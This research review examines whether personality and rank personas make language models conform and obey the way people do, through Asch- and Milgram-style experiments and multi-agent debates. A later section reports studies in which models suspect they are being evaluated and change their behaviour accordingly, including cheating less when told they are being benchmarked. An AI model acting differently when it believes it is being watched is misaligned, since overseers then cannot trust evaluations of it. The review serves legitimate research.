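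| Persona | Given to the stronger agent | Given to both weaker agents |
|---|---|---|
| High agreeableness | −11.1 | −3.8 |
| Low agreeableness | +9.6 | +4.8 |
| High extraversion | −3.0 | −3.9 |
| Low extraversion | −4.1 | −3.9 |

One debate question was what determines the standard dimensions of a key that locks a wheel to a shaft. Alone, the stronger agent correctly chose the shaft's diameter. After two weaker agents chose the key's thickness, it immediately adopted their answer. With the disagreeable persona, it kept its own answer, and both weaker agents switched to it in the next round. Across all the questions, making the stronger agent agreeable lowered the group's accuracy by 5.1 points, and making it disagreeable raised accuracy by 1.6 points.

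The results for extraversion suggest that a persona prompt may reduce an agent's influence whatever the trait. High and low extraversion should have had opposite effects, but the agent lost 3 or 4 points with either one. The weaker agents lost no more than that with high agreeableness. Xu and colleagues didn't test a prompt that described all five traits as neutral, so they couldn't separate the effect of the trait from the effect of having a persona at all.

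Besides naming a trait, Xu and colleagues told the agreeable agent to "favour updating your answer toward compromise" and the disagreeable one to resist changing its answer without strong counter-evidence. When they removed these instructions and only asked GPT-4o mini or Gemini 3 Flash to assume high or low agreeableness, the difference for the stronger agent was 4 points. With the full instructions, the difference for the same pair had been 18 points on one of the four question sets and 21 on another.

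Loaded wording had a similar effect on bargaining. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate the price of consumer products. GPT-4o agents reached a deal in 37 percent of negotiations without personas, 71 percent when the prompt described them as very agreeable, and 1 percent when it called them very unkind, selfish and cold. They reached a deal in 16 percent when a milder version of the disagreeable persona described them as direct, independent-minded and skeptical of consensus. The four conditions ranked in the same order for Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. An agent can concede on price without changing its beliefs, so these figures are only indirect evidence about conformity.

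Other studies of Big Five personas measure agreement or persuasion but don't show which agent gave way. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), highly agreeable agents reached consensus in 90 percent of cases and disagreeable ones in 70 percent. Extraversion made a larger difference, with rates of 80 and 40 percent. More agreeable personas were more persuasive in Liu and colleagues' moral debates but lost influence in Xu and colleagues' experiments. An instruction to compromise or the lack of a correct answer in moral dilemmas could explain this difference.

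In some simulations, the prompt states how open each persona is to influence. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026), which uses a panel of personas to evaluate software interfaces, calculates this value from each persona's agreeableness and neuroticism. Personas with higher values revised their ratings more, but this shows only that the model followed the values in the prompt.

### Is the effect larger than in people?

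The effect in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* is not clearly exaggerated when measured in percentage points. More and less agreeable personas differed by 2 to 8 points, and Franzen and Mader's experiment could have missed a difference of that size. The 4-point gap that Xu and colleagues found with a bare trait label is also small, especially because "high" and "low" describe the two ends of the scale, and people at the ends would differ more than two halves of a sample do.

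Agreeableness seems to explain more of the variation in conformity among personas than among people. A correlation of 0.2, about the smallest that Franzen and Mader could reliably have detected, would mean that agreeableness explained 4 percent of the differences between people. Among the nine models with a positive link, it explained from 5 to 75 percent of the differences between personas, and more than 40 percent in five of them. Part of this contrast comes from measurement, since 4,950 prompts measure a persona's conformity rate far more precisely than six trials measure a person's. Each model also scored the personas' agreeableness itself, so the same associations with a character could have affected both the score and the conformity rate. Even so, equally agreeable people seem to differ much more in how readily they conform than equally agreeable personas do. Other persona studies have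 found the same lack of variation within groups.

The comparison also mixes two kinds of pressure, because Franzen and Mader related personality only to errors in judging lines, not to the political answers that most resemble the sycophancy prompts. Openness, the only trait related to conformity in their experiment, has received little attention in models. Keluskar and colleagues found that low agreeableness made coding teams more argumentative and openness adjectives did not, but their agents faced no wrong majority. If personas reproduced Franzen and Mader's results, open ones would conform somewhat less than others, and agreeable ones would conform about as much as anyone else.

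## Do personality personas obey authority as people with those traits do?

When ordered to hurt someone, agreeable people have reasons both to obey and to refuse, because they tend to cooperate with whoever is in charge but also to sympathize with the victim. In a French version of Milgram's experiment, more agreeable people gave somewhat stronger shocks. But in what appears to be the only Milgram-type experiment with personality personas, the most agreeable personas stopped first.

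### Agreeable people on a fake game show

Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*, studied adults from the Paris region who thought they were helping to test a new television game. A rigged draw always made the participant the questioner and an actor the contestant, who had to remember 27 pairs of words. For each mistake, the questioner had to give a shock, starting at 20 volts and rising in steps of 20 to 460. The questioner heard recorded grunts from 80 volts, then screams and pleas to stop, and silence after 420 volts. If the questioner hesitated, the host, a weather presenter on national television, gave up to five prods, the last of which was "you can't make him lose; what will the audience think?"

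In one version of the experiment, the producer said that the show would go on air. In another, a production assistant ran on stage at 120 volts and called the game immoral. In these and the standard version, between 72 and 81 percent of questioners went to the end. When the host left the stage at 80 volts, 28 percent of questioners went to the end, though only seven people took part in that version.

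About eight months later, interviewers telephoned the participants for what they presented as an opinion poll. Bègue and colleagues left out the version in which the host walked off, which gave them 66 people. These people rated themselves on 40 adjectives that measure the Big Five, and the researchers compared the ratings with the strongest shock each person had given:

| Trait | Rank correlation with strongest shock | 95 percent confidence interval |
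|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.34 | 0.11 to 0.54 |
| Agreeableness | 0.26 | 0.03 to 0.47 |
| Neuroticism | 0.08 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Extraversion | 0.03 | −0.22 to 0.29 |
| Openness | −0.03 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Bègue and colleagues had predicted the first two results, reasoning that agreeable people avoid upsetting others and that conscientious people feel bound by duty and rules. Both traits still predicted stronger shocks when the researchers analyzed all five traits together.

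This is weak evidence to use as a benchmark. About three-quarters of the participants obeyed to the end, so the correlations depend heavily on the 15 or so who stopped. If the true correlation for agreeableness were 0.26, a study of this size would detect it only a little more than half the time, and small studies that do detect an effect tend to overestimate it. The agreeableness result (p = 0.039) would not remain significant after correcting for testing two traits, though the conscientiousness result (p = 0.006) would. Participants also described themselves after the experiment, so their behavior in it may have changed how they saw themselves. Bègue and colleagues think this unlikely to matter much, because these traits are fairly stable.

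The game also differed from Milgram's procedure in that the questioner and the contestant were a team who won if they got through all 27 questions, whereas Milgram's learner had nothing to gain from another shock. Agreeable questioners in particular could therefore see going on as loyalty to the contestant, and the host's last prod encouraged this view.

Earlier research is inconclusive. Bègue and colleagues cite studies that linked obedience to authoritarian attitudes and to trustfulness, but also a 2012 experiment in which no personality measure predicted who would refuse an unethical request. The human evidence suggests that agreeable people don't obey much less than others and may obey a little more.

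### An extremely agreeable teacher

In *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024, revised 2025), Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues tested personas with an adapted version of the shock story by Aher and colleagues. They replaced its named subjects with a character called "The Teacher" and added a sentence to the introduction listing the Teacher's personality traits. They left out personal names because names had made the stopping points more varied in preliminary runs.

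The method of describing traits comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They matched each Big Five trait with pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "unkind" and "kind", and used qualifiers to create nine levels of intensity. Level 1 is "extremely unkind", level 4 is "a bit unkind", level 5 is "neither unkind nor kind" and level 9 is "extremely kind". At each level, every adjective for the trait has the same qualifier.

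Zakazov and colleagues used all nine levels in the Ultimatum Game, where one player can reject the other's offer. To save money, they used only the two extremes in the shock story. They ran the story 50 times for each extreme of agreeableness and conscientiousness, and 50 times without a personality. As in the original simulation, they used the same model to judge whether the Teacher had stopped or only hesitated. If the Teacher hesitated, the run ended only after more than five attempts at one stage had failed to make it obey.

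The results give the average stage at which the Teacher withdrew. These figures can exceed 30, the number of switches on Milgram's machine, because the original story has 36 stages. In 30 of them the learner gives a wrong answer or none, and the Teacher must give a shock. In the other six the learner answers correctly. The learner starts pounding on the wall at stage 27 (315 volts), and stage 36 is 450 volts. The table shows the average final stage, with the standard deviation in brackets:

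| Personality | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 (8.2) | 33.4 (4.9) | 24.6 (13.3) |
| Least agreeable | 33.9 (5.5) | 35.4 (3.7) | 27.1 (13.1) |
| Most agreeable | 5.5 (2.9) | 24.7 (12.9) | 15.4 (13.7) |
| Least conscientious | 28.5 (8.8) | 33.3 (7.9) | 19.1 (14.9) |
| Most conscientious | 29.2 (5.8) | 33.5 (7.2) | 25.3 (13.6) |

In all three models, the most agreeable Teacher withdrew earliest and the least agreeable one went furthest, the opposite of the French result. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o, whose most agreeable Teacher stopped on average between 60 and 75 volts, long before the learner had complained. None of Milgram's 40 teachers stopped before 300 volts, and all 66 people in the French sample gave shocks of at least 100 volts.

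The effect was also larger than in people. Converting the difference between the most and least agreeable Teachers into a correlation gives about −0.95 for GPT-4o, −0.49 for DeepSeek and −0.40 for Llama, compared with 0.26 for the French participants. Comparing only the two extremes inflates the models' figures, because few people have such extreme traits. But even in Llama, where runs varied enormously, the effect wasn't small.

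Most of the change came from the agreeable end of the scale. The least agreeable Teacher went only two to five stages further than a Teacher with no personality, partly because the Teacher with no personality already got close to the last stage. DeepSeek's Teacher, for example, reached stage 33.4 on average without a personality, so no description could have added more than 2.6 stages.

Zakazov and colleagues reworded the introduction and ran GPT-4o another 20 times with each extreme of agreeableness. The most agreeable Teacher stopped at stage 7.1 on average and the least agreeable at 35.3, so the reversal didn't depend on one version of the introduction. But they kept the same kind of adjective list, so this doesn't show that another description of an agreeable person would have the same effect.

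### Why conscientiousness did little

Neither the most nor the least conscientious Teacher differed significantly from the model without a personality. The two were less than one stage apart in GPT-4o and DeepSeek. In Llama, the most conscientious Teacher went six stages further than the least conscientious one, the same direction as the human result. That gap has a p-value of about 0.03, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, but one such result among three models could easily be chance.

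The models probably didn't ignore the description. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, used the same kind of adjectives with GPT-4.1 and several other models. Prompts for low conscientiousness reduced scores by 20 to 40 percentage points on safety tests, which include questions about ethics and common misconceptions. They also substantially reduced scores on general knowledge tests.

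A model told to be "extremely careless" and "extremely lazy" can easily show those traits by answering exam questions badly, but they have less bearing on whether a character presses a switch. Most of the adjectives for conscientiousness concern order, effort and thrift. "Responsible" is more relevant, but a responsible Teacher might either finish the procedure or protect the learner. In people, conscientiousness also involves a sense of duty, which the adjectives barely cover.

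### Does "agreeable" just mean "good"?

Zakazov and colleagues suggest that the models treated agreeableness as a measure of how good or evil the Teacher was. The most agreeable Teachers often expressed remorse and worry about the learner, and apologized for the shocks.

The adjectives support this reading. In the list by Serapio-García and colleagues, an agreeable person is trustful, moral, honest, kind, generous, altruistic, cooperative, humble, sympathetic, unselfish and agreeable, and a disagreeable person is the opposite of each. The prompt therefore describes the least agreeable Teacher as extremely immoral and extremely unkind, and the most agreeable as extremely moral and extremely kind, so few readers would expect the most agreeable one to give a stranger electric shocks.

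The least agreeable Teacher is also described as "extremely uncooperative", yet it followed the experimenter's orders nearly to the end. The words about morality and kindness seem to have had more effect than the one about cooperation. Or the traits may not have conflicted, because a cruel Teacher might want to give the shocks anyway.

That possibility makes it hard to call the result obedience. Zakazov and colleagues ran no version without orders, so they can't tell a Teacher who obeys from one who enjoys hurting people. The French experiment did include a version in which the host left.

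### Kindness against deference

A narrower explanation is that the agreeable persona is both kind and deferential, and that its kindness outweighed its deference in this story. If so, agreeable personas should yield readily when doing so hurts nobody else, and other experiments suggest that they do. Zakazov and colleagues found that more agreeable personas generally accepted unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game more often, as agreeable people do. Accepting such an offer disadvantages only the persona. Shah and colleagues found that agreeable personas endorsed users' opinions more often than disagreeable ones did in most models, and agreeing with an opinion harms nobody in particular.

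Bose found an even sharper contrast when another agent asked gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, for a costly favor. The model complied every time when given the agreeable persona and almost never when given the disagreeable one. Bose described the agreeable persona as valuing group harmony and used no adjectives such as "moral", so the difference in wording may matter as much as the absence of a victim.

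These results fit a conflict between kindness and deference better than a general rule that agreeable personas resist pressure. They don't rule out the good-and-evil reading, since a good person might also accept a poor offer and do favors. It would help to split the adjectives between two Teachers, one "extremely cooperative, extremely trustful and extremely humble" and the other "extremely kind, extremely sympathetic and extremely moral". If the first went further than a Teacher without a personality and the second stopped early, agreeableness would contain two opposing effects, and the full list would have hidden one of them.

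People presumably feel the same conflict between deference and kindness, so this explanation still has to account for why agreeable people obeyed slightly more in Paris while agreeable personas obeyed much less. One reason may be that ordinary people differ modestly in agreeableness, while the prompts used the most extreme words available. Intermediate levels might have produced a smaller effect, or even one in the same direction as in people. In the Ultimatum Game, acceptance did not always rise or fall steadily from one level to the next, so results at the extremes can't reliably predict what happens between them.

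### What a kind character does in a story

When a story introduces a character as "extremely kind", readers expect the character to act kindly. People who volunteer for an experiment aren't introduced this way, but the persona was, and the model may simply have continued the story as expected. This would explain why GPT-4o's agreeable Teacher stopped before the learner had shown any distress that could arouse sympathy. The introduction had already described the Teacher and the shock machine.

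People also predict obedience badly, as the Yale students' guesses about Milgram's procedure showed. A model trained on people's writing could have learned the same mistaken belief that decent people refuse. Its agreeable Teacher would then act as people *think* kind people do, much as the models studied by Wang and colleagues sometimes matched outsiders' ideas of a group. Asking human readers to guess how far the "extremely kind" Teacher will go would test this.

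Zakazov and colleagues chose the third person because the models had almost certainly read about Milgram. They hoped that a story about "The Teacher" would bring out how such a character would behave instead of a textbook opinion about what is right. They point out that some Teachers hardly ever withdrew, which a model trying to give the morally correct answer would not write. This is a fair argument that the models weren't simply moralizing, but it doesn't show whether the Teachers behaved as agreeable people do or only as agreeable characters do.

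### The part played by safety training

Explicit safety refusals can't be the main reason agreeable Teachers stopped early, although training chat models to refuse harmful requests might play a part. GPT-4o produced nine safety refusals in the 50 runs without a personality, five in the runs with the least agreeable Teacher and one in the runs with the most agreeable. The most agreeable Teacher's runs were much shorter, so it had fewer chances to refuse, but one refusal can't explain 50 early withdrawals. DeepSeek and Llama produced no safety refusals, and their agreeable Teachers also stopped early.

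Training could still affect what the model writes without making it refuse. Zakazov and colleagues compared the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o. The August version was less inclined to write violent actions overall, and it reacted much more strongly to the most agreeable description. They conclude that training after the initial stage can change how a model responds to a personality. This fits the idea that safety training enlarged the effect in GPT-4o, but an update changes many things at once. Comparing a base model with the chat model made from it, using the same story, would be more informative.

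### How far the result can be trusted

Using the model as its own judge could have made agreeable personas look less obedient than they were. As in the simulation by Aher and colleagues, the judge may have counted a Teacher who only checked with the experimenter as stopping. Agreeable Teachers often apologized and worried about the learner, which could make such mistakes more likely.

Mistakes about when the experiment ended probably don't explain the whole effect in GPT-4o. Its most agreeable Teacher disobeyed an average of 1.1 times per stage, compared with 0.5 for the Teacher without a personality and 0.3 for the least agreeable one. But the same judge counted how often each Teacher disobeyed. In DeepSeek, the most agreeable Teacher disobeyed only slightly more often than the one without a personality (0.27 against 0.23 times per stage), so the evidence for that model comes mostly from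 the judge's decisions about when the experiment had stopped. People could check the judge's decisions by reading a sample of the transcripts.

The results leave out several models. GPT-3.5 couldn't keep to the story, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inconsistently, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly apologized and said that it could not pretend. Zakazov and colleagues also discarded individual runs that strayed from the story or in which the judge failed to give a usable answer after five retries. The reversal is therefore a finding about models that were willing and able to write this story. It is weak evidence about how a model that would refuse the part would behave, or about whether an assistant with an agreeable persona would carry out a harmful order from its own user.

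All 50 runs of each personality also use the same description, and removing the names made the runs more alike. To match the French sample more closely, an experimenter could use many different characters and measure their agreeableness separately, as Shah and colleagues did, instead of writing it into the prompt.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with personality personas on newer models. *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) reports more recent Milgram-type tests, and the Israeli news site CTech describes others by a University of Haifa team. The reported findings cover how far models obey, but not how personality changes their obedience. The evidence that agreeableness has the opposite effect on obedience in models from the one it has in people still comes from three models released in 2024.

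## Does a persona simulate a trait or only follow an instruction?

When a model with an agreeable persona goes along with a wrong majority, it may be simulating the trait by working out what a warm, trusting person would do. It may instead be following an instruction, since telling a model that its persona "values group harmony highly" is close to telling it to agree. Or it may have recognized Asch's conformity experiment and reproduced the result described in its training data.

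A single yielding rate is consistent with all of these explanations, but they predict different results when the prompt changes. If the model simulates a trait, the trait should also appear in situations that the persona's description doesn't mention. If the model follows words that name the outcome, the persona's effect should disappear when the experimenter removes those words. If the model recognizes the experiment, the effect should depend on whether the prompt names the experiment or makes it look familiar.

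### Naming Asch's experiment

Bose's benchmark, PsyAgentBench, reruns classic psychology experiments on language models in versions that help show whether recognizing the experiment changes a model's behavior. In the conformity experiment, five scripted peers write the same wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model answers. The system prompt identifies the task as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment in the named condition and presents the same questions as a routine group task in the blind condition.

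Bose also varied the content and the persona. The textbook version asks about the lengths of lines, as Asch did, while the invented version asks the model to match strings of symbols. The system prompt contains either no persona or one sentence that makes the model agreeable or disagreeable. Bose ran every combination on three open-weight models. This table shows how often each model gave the group's wrong answer, based on about 120 trials per figure:

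| Model | Content | Blind, no persona | Named, no persona | Named, agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Textbook | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Invented | 0.9% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Textbook | 0.0% | 0.4% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Invented | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Textbook | 0.0% | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Invented | 0.0% | 39.2% | 85.8% |

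Naming the experiment made no difference to the Llama models without a persona, but it raised gpt-oss-120B's conformity on the line task from 0 to 83.3 percent. The model seems to have judged the lines correctly, because when it conformed, it stated the correct answer before giving the group's. In one case it wrote that it was following the group although the correct line was 15 units long.

On Asch's line-judgment task, gpt-oss-120B conformed more than twice as often as his human subjects. This looks more like acting out the experiment's best-known lesson, that people conform, than reproducing the human rate.

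The name could also have worked as an instruction, because it includes the word "conformity". Even a model that knew nothing about Asch could have guessed what the experimenter was looking for. Bose accepts this possibility and so treats recognition as only one interpretation of the result. Calling the study "a replication of Asch (1955)" would remove the hint, but only for a model that doesn't know what Asch studied.

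### What a blind rate of zero means

The blind results suggest that, on questions as easy as Bose's, models conform only when the prompt names the experiment. On harder questions, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found substantial conformity in six newer models without naming any experiment or assigning a persona. One question asked which feeling Anna couldn't shake when she saw trigonometry problems on her exam. GPT-6 Sol always chose "dread" over "anxiety" when it answered alone. It chose "anxiety" in 96 percent of trials after five other participants had done so, but it never followed them when they chose "excitement".

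The results suggest that those models used other people's choices as evidence for deciding between two plausible words, rather than acting out Asch's experiment. They may have noticed the resemblance to the experiment, since the prompt listed the answers of numbered participants. But Asch's subjects are famous for accepting plainly wrong answers, so a model imitating them should also have chosen "excitement" when the group did.

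Bose's blind condition shows that these three models don't abandon an obvious answer merely because five peers do. The result is weak evidence of how they would behave when unsure. Because the conformity rate was already zero, these questions could only have revealed personas that increase conformity.

### Adding one agreeable sentence

Neither the experiment's name nor the agreeable sentence was enough to make Llama 3.3 70B conform often. Given the name but no persona, the model conformed in 0.4 percent of the textbook trials. Given both the name and the agreeable sentence, it conformed in 46.2 percent of the textbook trials but only 3.8 percent of the trials with invented symbols.

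The model agreed with the group about the familiar lines but not about the symbols, which suggests that it recognized Asch's experiment. If it had only been obeying the phrase about group harmony, or simulating a warm and cooperative character, it should have agreed about both. The persona may then determine which kind of participant the model plays, and the sentence describing it as agreeable suggests one of Asch's subjects who yielded rather than one who never did.

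The effect carried over much better in gpt-oss-120B, where conformity fell only from 96.7 percent on the lines to 85.8 percent on the invented symbols. The agreeable sentence added 47 points on the symbols and 13 on the lines, where the rate was already close to its maximum. This model may have learned a general rule about how subjects in conformity experiments behave, or it may have been following the sentence about harmony. Either would produce conformity with symbols as well as with lines.

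When they matched symbols alone, the Llama models made mistakes up to 10 percent of the time, more often than gpt-oss-120B. Bose corrected for this but doesn't think the correction fully removes the problem. Even so, an error rate that low can't explain most of a 42-point fall.

The published tables don't give the agreeable persona's conformity rate in the blind condition, which is the comparison most relevant to ordinary persona experiments. Bose has released the individual trials, so other researchers could calculate it. A high rate would mean the agreeable sentence was enough by itself, while a rate near zero would mean it worked only in combination with the experiment's name.

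The disagreeable sentence eliminated conformity in all three models, but the Llama models barely conformed even without a persona. The only evidence that the sentence can cancel a strong tendency to conform comes from gpt-oss-120B, which showed that tendency only when the prompt named the experiment.

### Wording overlap

Bose's sentence for the agreeable persona mentions group harmony, and the one for the disagreeable persona mentions disagreeing with others, so counting how often the model disagrees measures something close to what the prompt requested. Bose acknowledges this overlap and treats the results as effects of these two sentences, not of agreeableness. Bose plans a follow-up experiment that would describe the same personalities through behavior.

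Naming a trait in the prompt, or telling the agent how to act on it, can matter a lot. When Xu and colleagues removed the instructions about compromising or resisting, the gap between agreeable and disagreeable agents shrank sharply. Shah and colleagues described characters without naming the trait and found a small gap.

Another test is whether a persona changes both what a model says about itself and what it does. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues ran this test on 12 chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in *The Personality Illusion* (2025). Each model filled in a personality questionnaire. It also answered moral dilemmas before and after reading a user's conflicting opinion.

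An agreeable persona made the models rate themselves as much more agreeable but had no detectable effect on how often they switched to the user's opinion (p = 0.67). Han and colleagues conclude that persona prompts change how models describe themselves without reliably changing their behavior. This is consistent with the models following an instruction rather than simulating a trait, because the word "agreeable" in a prompt nearly determines the answers to a questionnaire about agreeableness but leaves open how to respond to a moral dilemma.

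But the lack of an effect is weak evidence that the models failed to simulate the trait, because Franzen and Mader found no significant link between agreeableness and conformity in people either. A model that faithfully simulated an agreeable person might describe itself as kind and still keep its opinion. Han and colleagues provide stronger evidence that models don't simulate traits, because their results cover several traits and tasks, including risk-taking and honesty. Of the significant relationships they found between traits and behavior, only 52 percent were in the direction expected from human research, about what chance would give.

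### A favor that made no difference

In Bose's reciprocity experiment, the persona's wording completely determines the outcome. A scripted peer either does the model an unrequested favor or doesn't, and then makes a burdensome request. The experiment measures how much more often the model agrees after receiving the favor.

gpt-oss-120B agreed 100 percent of the time with the agreeable persona and about 0 percent of the time with the disagreeable one, whether or not it had received the favor. Naming the experiment or inventing the content changed neither result. The favor therefore had no measured effect with either persona, but this doesn't show that either character is indifferent to favors, because agreement rates at the extremes can hide an effect.

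Only the model without a persona left room for an effect, and its results were inconsistent. After a favor, it complied 1.23 times as often in the named textbook version but only 0.77 times as often in the blind invented version. A milder persona, such as one that "usually helps colleagues when it has time", or a more demanding request might have left more room for an effect.

### The same sentence in other experiments

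In gpt-oss-120B, the only model Bose used for the other experiments, the disagreeable sentence did not weaken every effect that depends on suggestion. We would expect it to if personas simply made a model more or less suggestible.

One test examined framing. People choosing how to respond to a disease outbreak tend to prefer a guaranteed outcome when the options describe lives saved and a gamble when they describe lives lost, even though the outcomes are equivalent. In the named textbook version without a persona, gpt-oss-120B chose the guaranteed option 62 percentage points more often when the options described lives saved rather than lives lost. With the disagreeable persona, it chose that option 32 points less often. The same persona sentence did not change the model's response to sunk costs, where people tend to continue a failing project because of what they have already spent on it.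 The model showed virtually no sunk-cost effect with any persona.

Bose concludes that a single score for a model's susceptibility to bias would hide these differences. That is reasonable, but the results don't show which explanation of the persona effect is right. Agreeableness in people isn't a general tendency to fall for every bias, so a faithful simulation wouldn't change all biases equally. The sunk-cost effect was also already absent, so the disagreeable sentence had nothing to reduce.

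The reversal in framing is harder to explain as a trait, because being skeptical or independent-minded doesn't obviously make a person gamble with lives that a safer plan would save. The model may have recognized the experiment and had its disagreeable character do the opposite of what subjects usually do. The blind condition supports this idea, because the reversal there was much smaller on invented content (14 points) and absent on the textbook version. But Bose used only one scenario of each type, so other scenarios might give different results.

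### Newer models may suspect a test

A blind condition is useful only if the model doesn't work out what the experimenter has left unsaid. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

That was a safety test, and a question about line lengths may arouse less suspicion. Suspecting a test is also different from recognizing Asch's experiment and knowing its result. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, separated general suspicion from beliefs about a test's purpose. They studied six models on long tasks in which an agent had to decide how to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Telling the agent it was being evaluated had no significant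 effect. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially, raising it if the description was correct and lowering it if the description was wrong.

This is the closest thing so far to the false-label test that Bose proposes but has not run, in which the prompt would name the wrong experiment. It suggests that vague suspicion may do little harm to a conformity experiment, but guessing its purpose could do a lot.

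Telling a model the purpose of a question can also change how it reaches its answer. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to answer as the leader of a country and say how willing they were to start a war. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered their average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100. The chance of winning had the largest influence on 17 of the models without this sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 when it was added.

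Chupilkin can't say which words caused the effect. The result means that a label in a persona experiment might change both how often the model yields overall and how much the persona matters. A persona's effect measured only in the named condition may therefore differ in the blind one.

The newest models may react even to a general mention of testing. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in which two Anthropic models were told that their task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

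Reading a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test would catch some cases, but not all. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what models learn about evaluations during training may change their behavior even when they never mention a test. Models that do mention a test may not act on that suspicion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behavior.

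Anthropic's own figures leave the same uncertainty. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models, but gave little indication of how that awareness had changed the model's behavior.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

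A better experiment would vary the trait, the outcome words and the experiment's name independently. It could use invented characters such as these:

- **Warm:** "You are Ana. You remember your neighbors' birthdays, lend your tools to anyone who asks and assume that strangers mean well."
- **Cold:** "You are Ana. You rarely do favors, keep count of what people owe you and assume that strangers want something."

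Each character would appear with and without the sentence "You value group harmony highly." A fifth persona would consist only of "You are Ana." Bose suggests using a bare name as a control to test whether having any identity makes the model refuse less often, and it would be just as useful here.

The questions should be ones on which the model yields only sometimes, such as which of two similar words to use. Half the prompts would describe the peers as participants in a study, and half as colleagues choosing a word for a brochure. Each prompt would either mention no experiment, name Asch's experiment, or name a study of reactance, which is people's tendency to resist pressure. Anchoring, Bose's own example of a false label, would be less informative than reactance because people in anchoring experiments also move toward a number someone else supplied.

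The three explanations predict different results:

| Comparison | Enacting a trait | Following outcome words | Recognizing the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm or cold character, without the harmony sentence | The characters yield at different rates | No difference | No difference |
| Harmony sentence added | Little change if it doesn't fit the character | Both characters yield more | Little change |
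| Asch or reactance named | Little change | Little change | More yielding with Asch, less with reactance |
| Study or brochure, with no experiment named | Little change | Little change | More yielding in the study |

More than one prediction could be right, since the effect in Llama 3.3 70B seems to require both the agreeable sentence and familiar lines. The design therefore needs every combination of five personas, three labels and two settings, each with and without peers, which makes 60 conditions. At 200 trials per condition, that is 12,000 model calls, less than a third of the number in Bose's dataset. This would easily detect effects as large as Bose's, but detecting a difference of a few points, like the one in people, would take many more trials.

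After each final answer, the experimenter could ask the model which study the task resembled and what result it expected. Asking afterward keeps the question from influencing the answer, though it might lead the model to identify a resemblance it had not identified while answering.

The same characters should then face a majority whose wrong answer would hurt someone, such as a dangerous dose of medicine. A model that enacts warmth should have Ana object to protect the patient, while one that only follows the words about harmony should still have her agree.

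## Does a lower rank make a model defer?

Calling a model a trainee in a persona prompt also suggests whose judgment should count, so we might expect rank to affect deference more directly than personality does. In people, though, the best-known evidence on rank is weaker than commonly believed.

### Milgram's other authorities

Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment, and some of them changed who gave the orders or where. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, brought the results together:

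| Who gave the orders, and where | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The experimenter, in the room at Yale | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| The experimenter, in a shabby office in Bridgeport without Yale's name | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| The experimenter, who went away and left recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| The experimenter, who went away and left a telephone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Another participant, whom the experimenter had put in charge | 11 of 20 (55%) |
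| Another participant, who only suggested the shock levels | 4 of 20 (20%) |

More than half of teachers obeyed an ordinary man when the experimenter had put him in charge, although textbooks often use the 20 percent result to show that people don't obey such a man. Haslam and colleagues think that result came from the lack of a direct order. Across the 21 versions they analyzed, 12 percent of teachers went to 450 volts when nobody ordered them to raise the shocks, compared with 49 percent when somebody did.

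The Bridgeport result is also weak evidence that prestige matters. The learner there mentioned heart trouble, and Milgram ran the same script at Yale with two pairs of actors. At Yale, 26 of 40 people reached the last switch with one pair and 20 of 40 with the other. The second figure is almost the same as Bridgeport's. In a regression on all 21 versions of the experiment, the setting made no significant difference to obedience. Orders from a peer were associated with slightly more obedience than orders from a researcher, though Haslam and colleagues warn that this may be unreliable.

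People obeyed much less when the authority was absent or gave no clear order. It is uncertain whether they also obeyed less when the authority had a lower status.

### Own rank, the other speaker's rank and real ability

These versions changed the person giving the orders but not the teacher's rank. With models, an experimenter can change the model's rank, the other speaker's, or both. The other speaker may also actually be better at the task, for example because it runs on a stronger model.

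Deferring to real ability is sensible. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90 percent of the time and another 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the better model is right in 0.9 × 0.4 ÷ (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 86 percent of cases, so the weaker one should nearly always switch. A title is some evidence of ability, so following it can also be reasonable, but it is a mistake when the model has better evidence.

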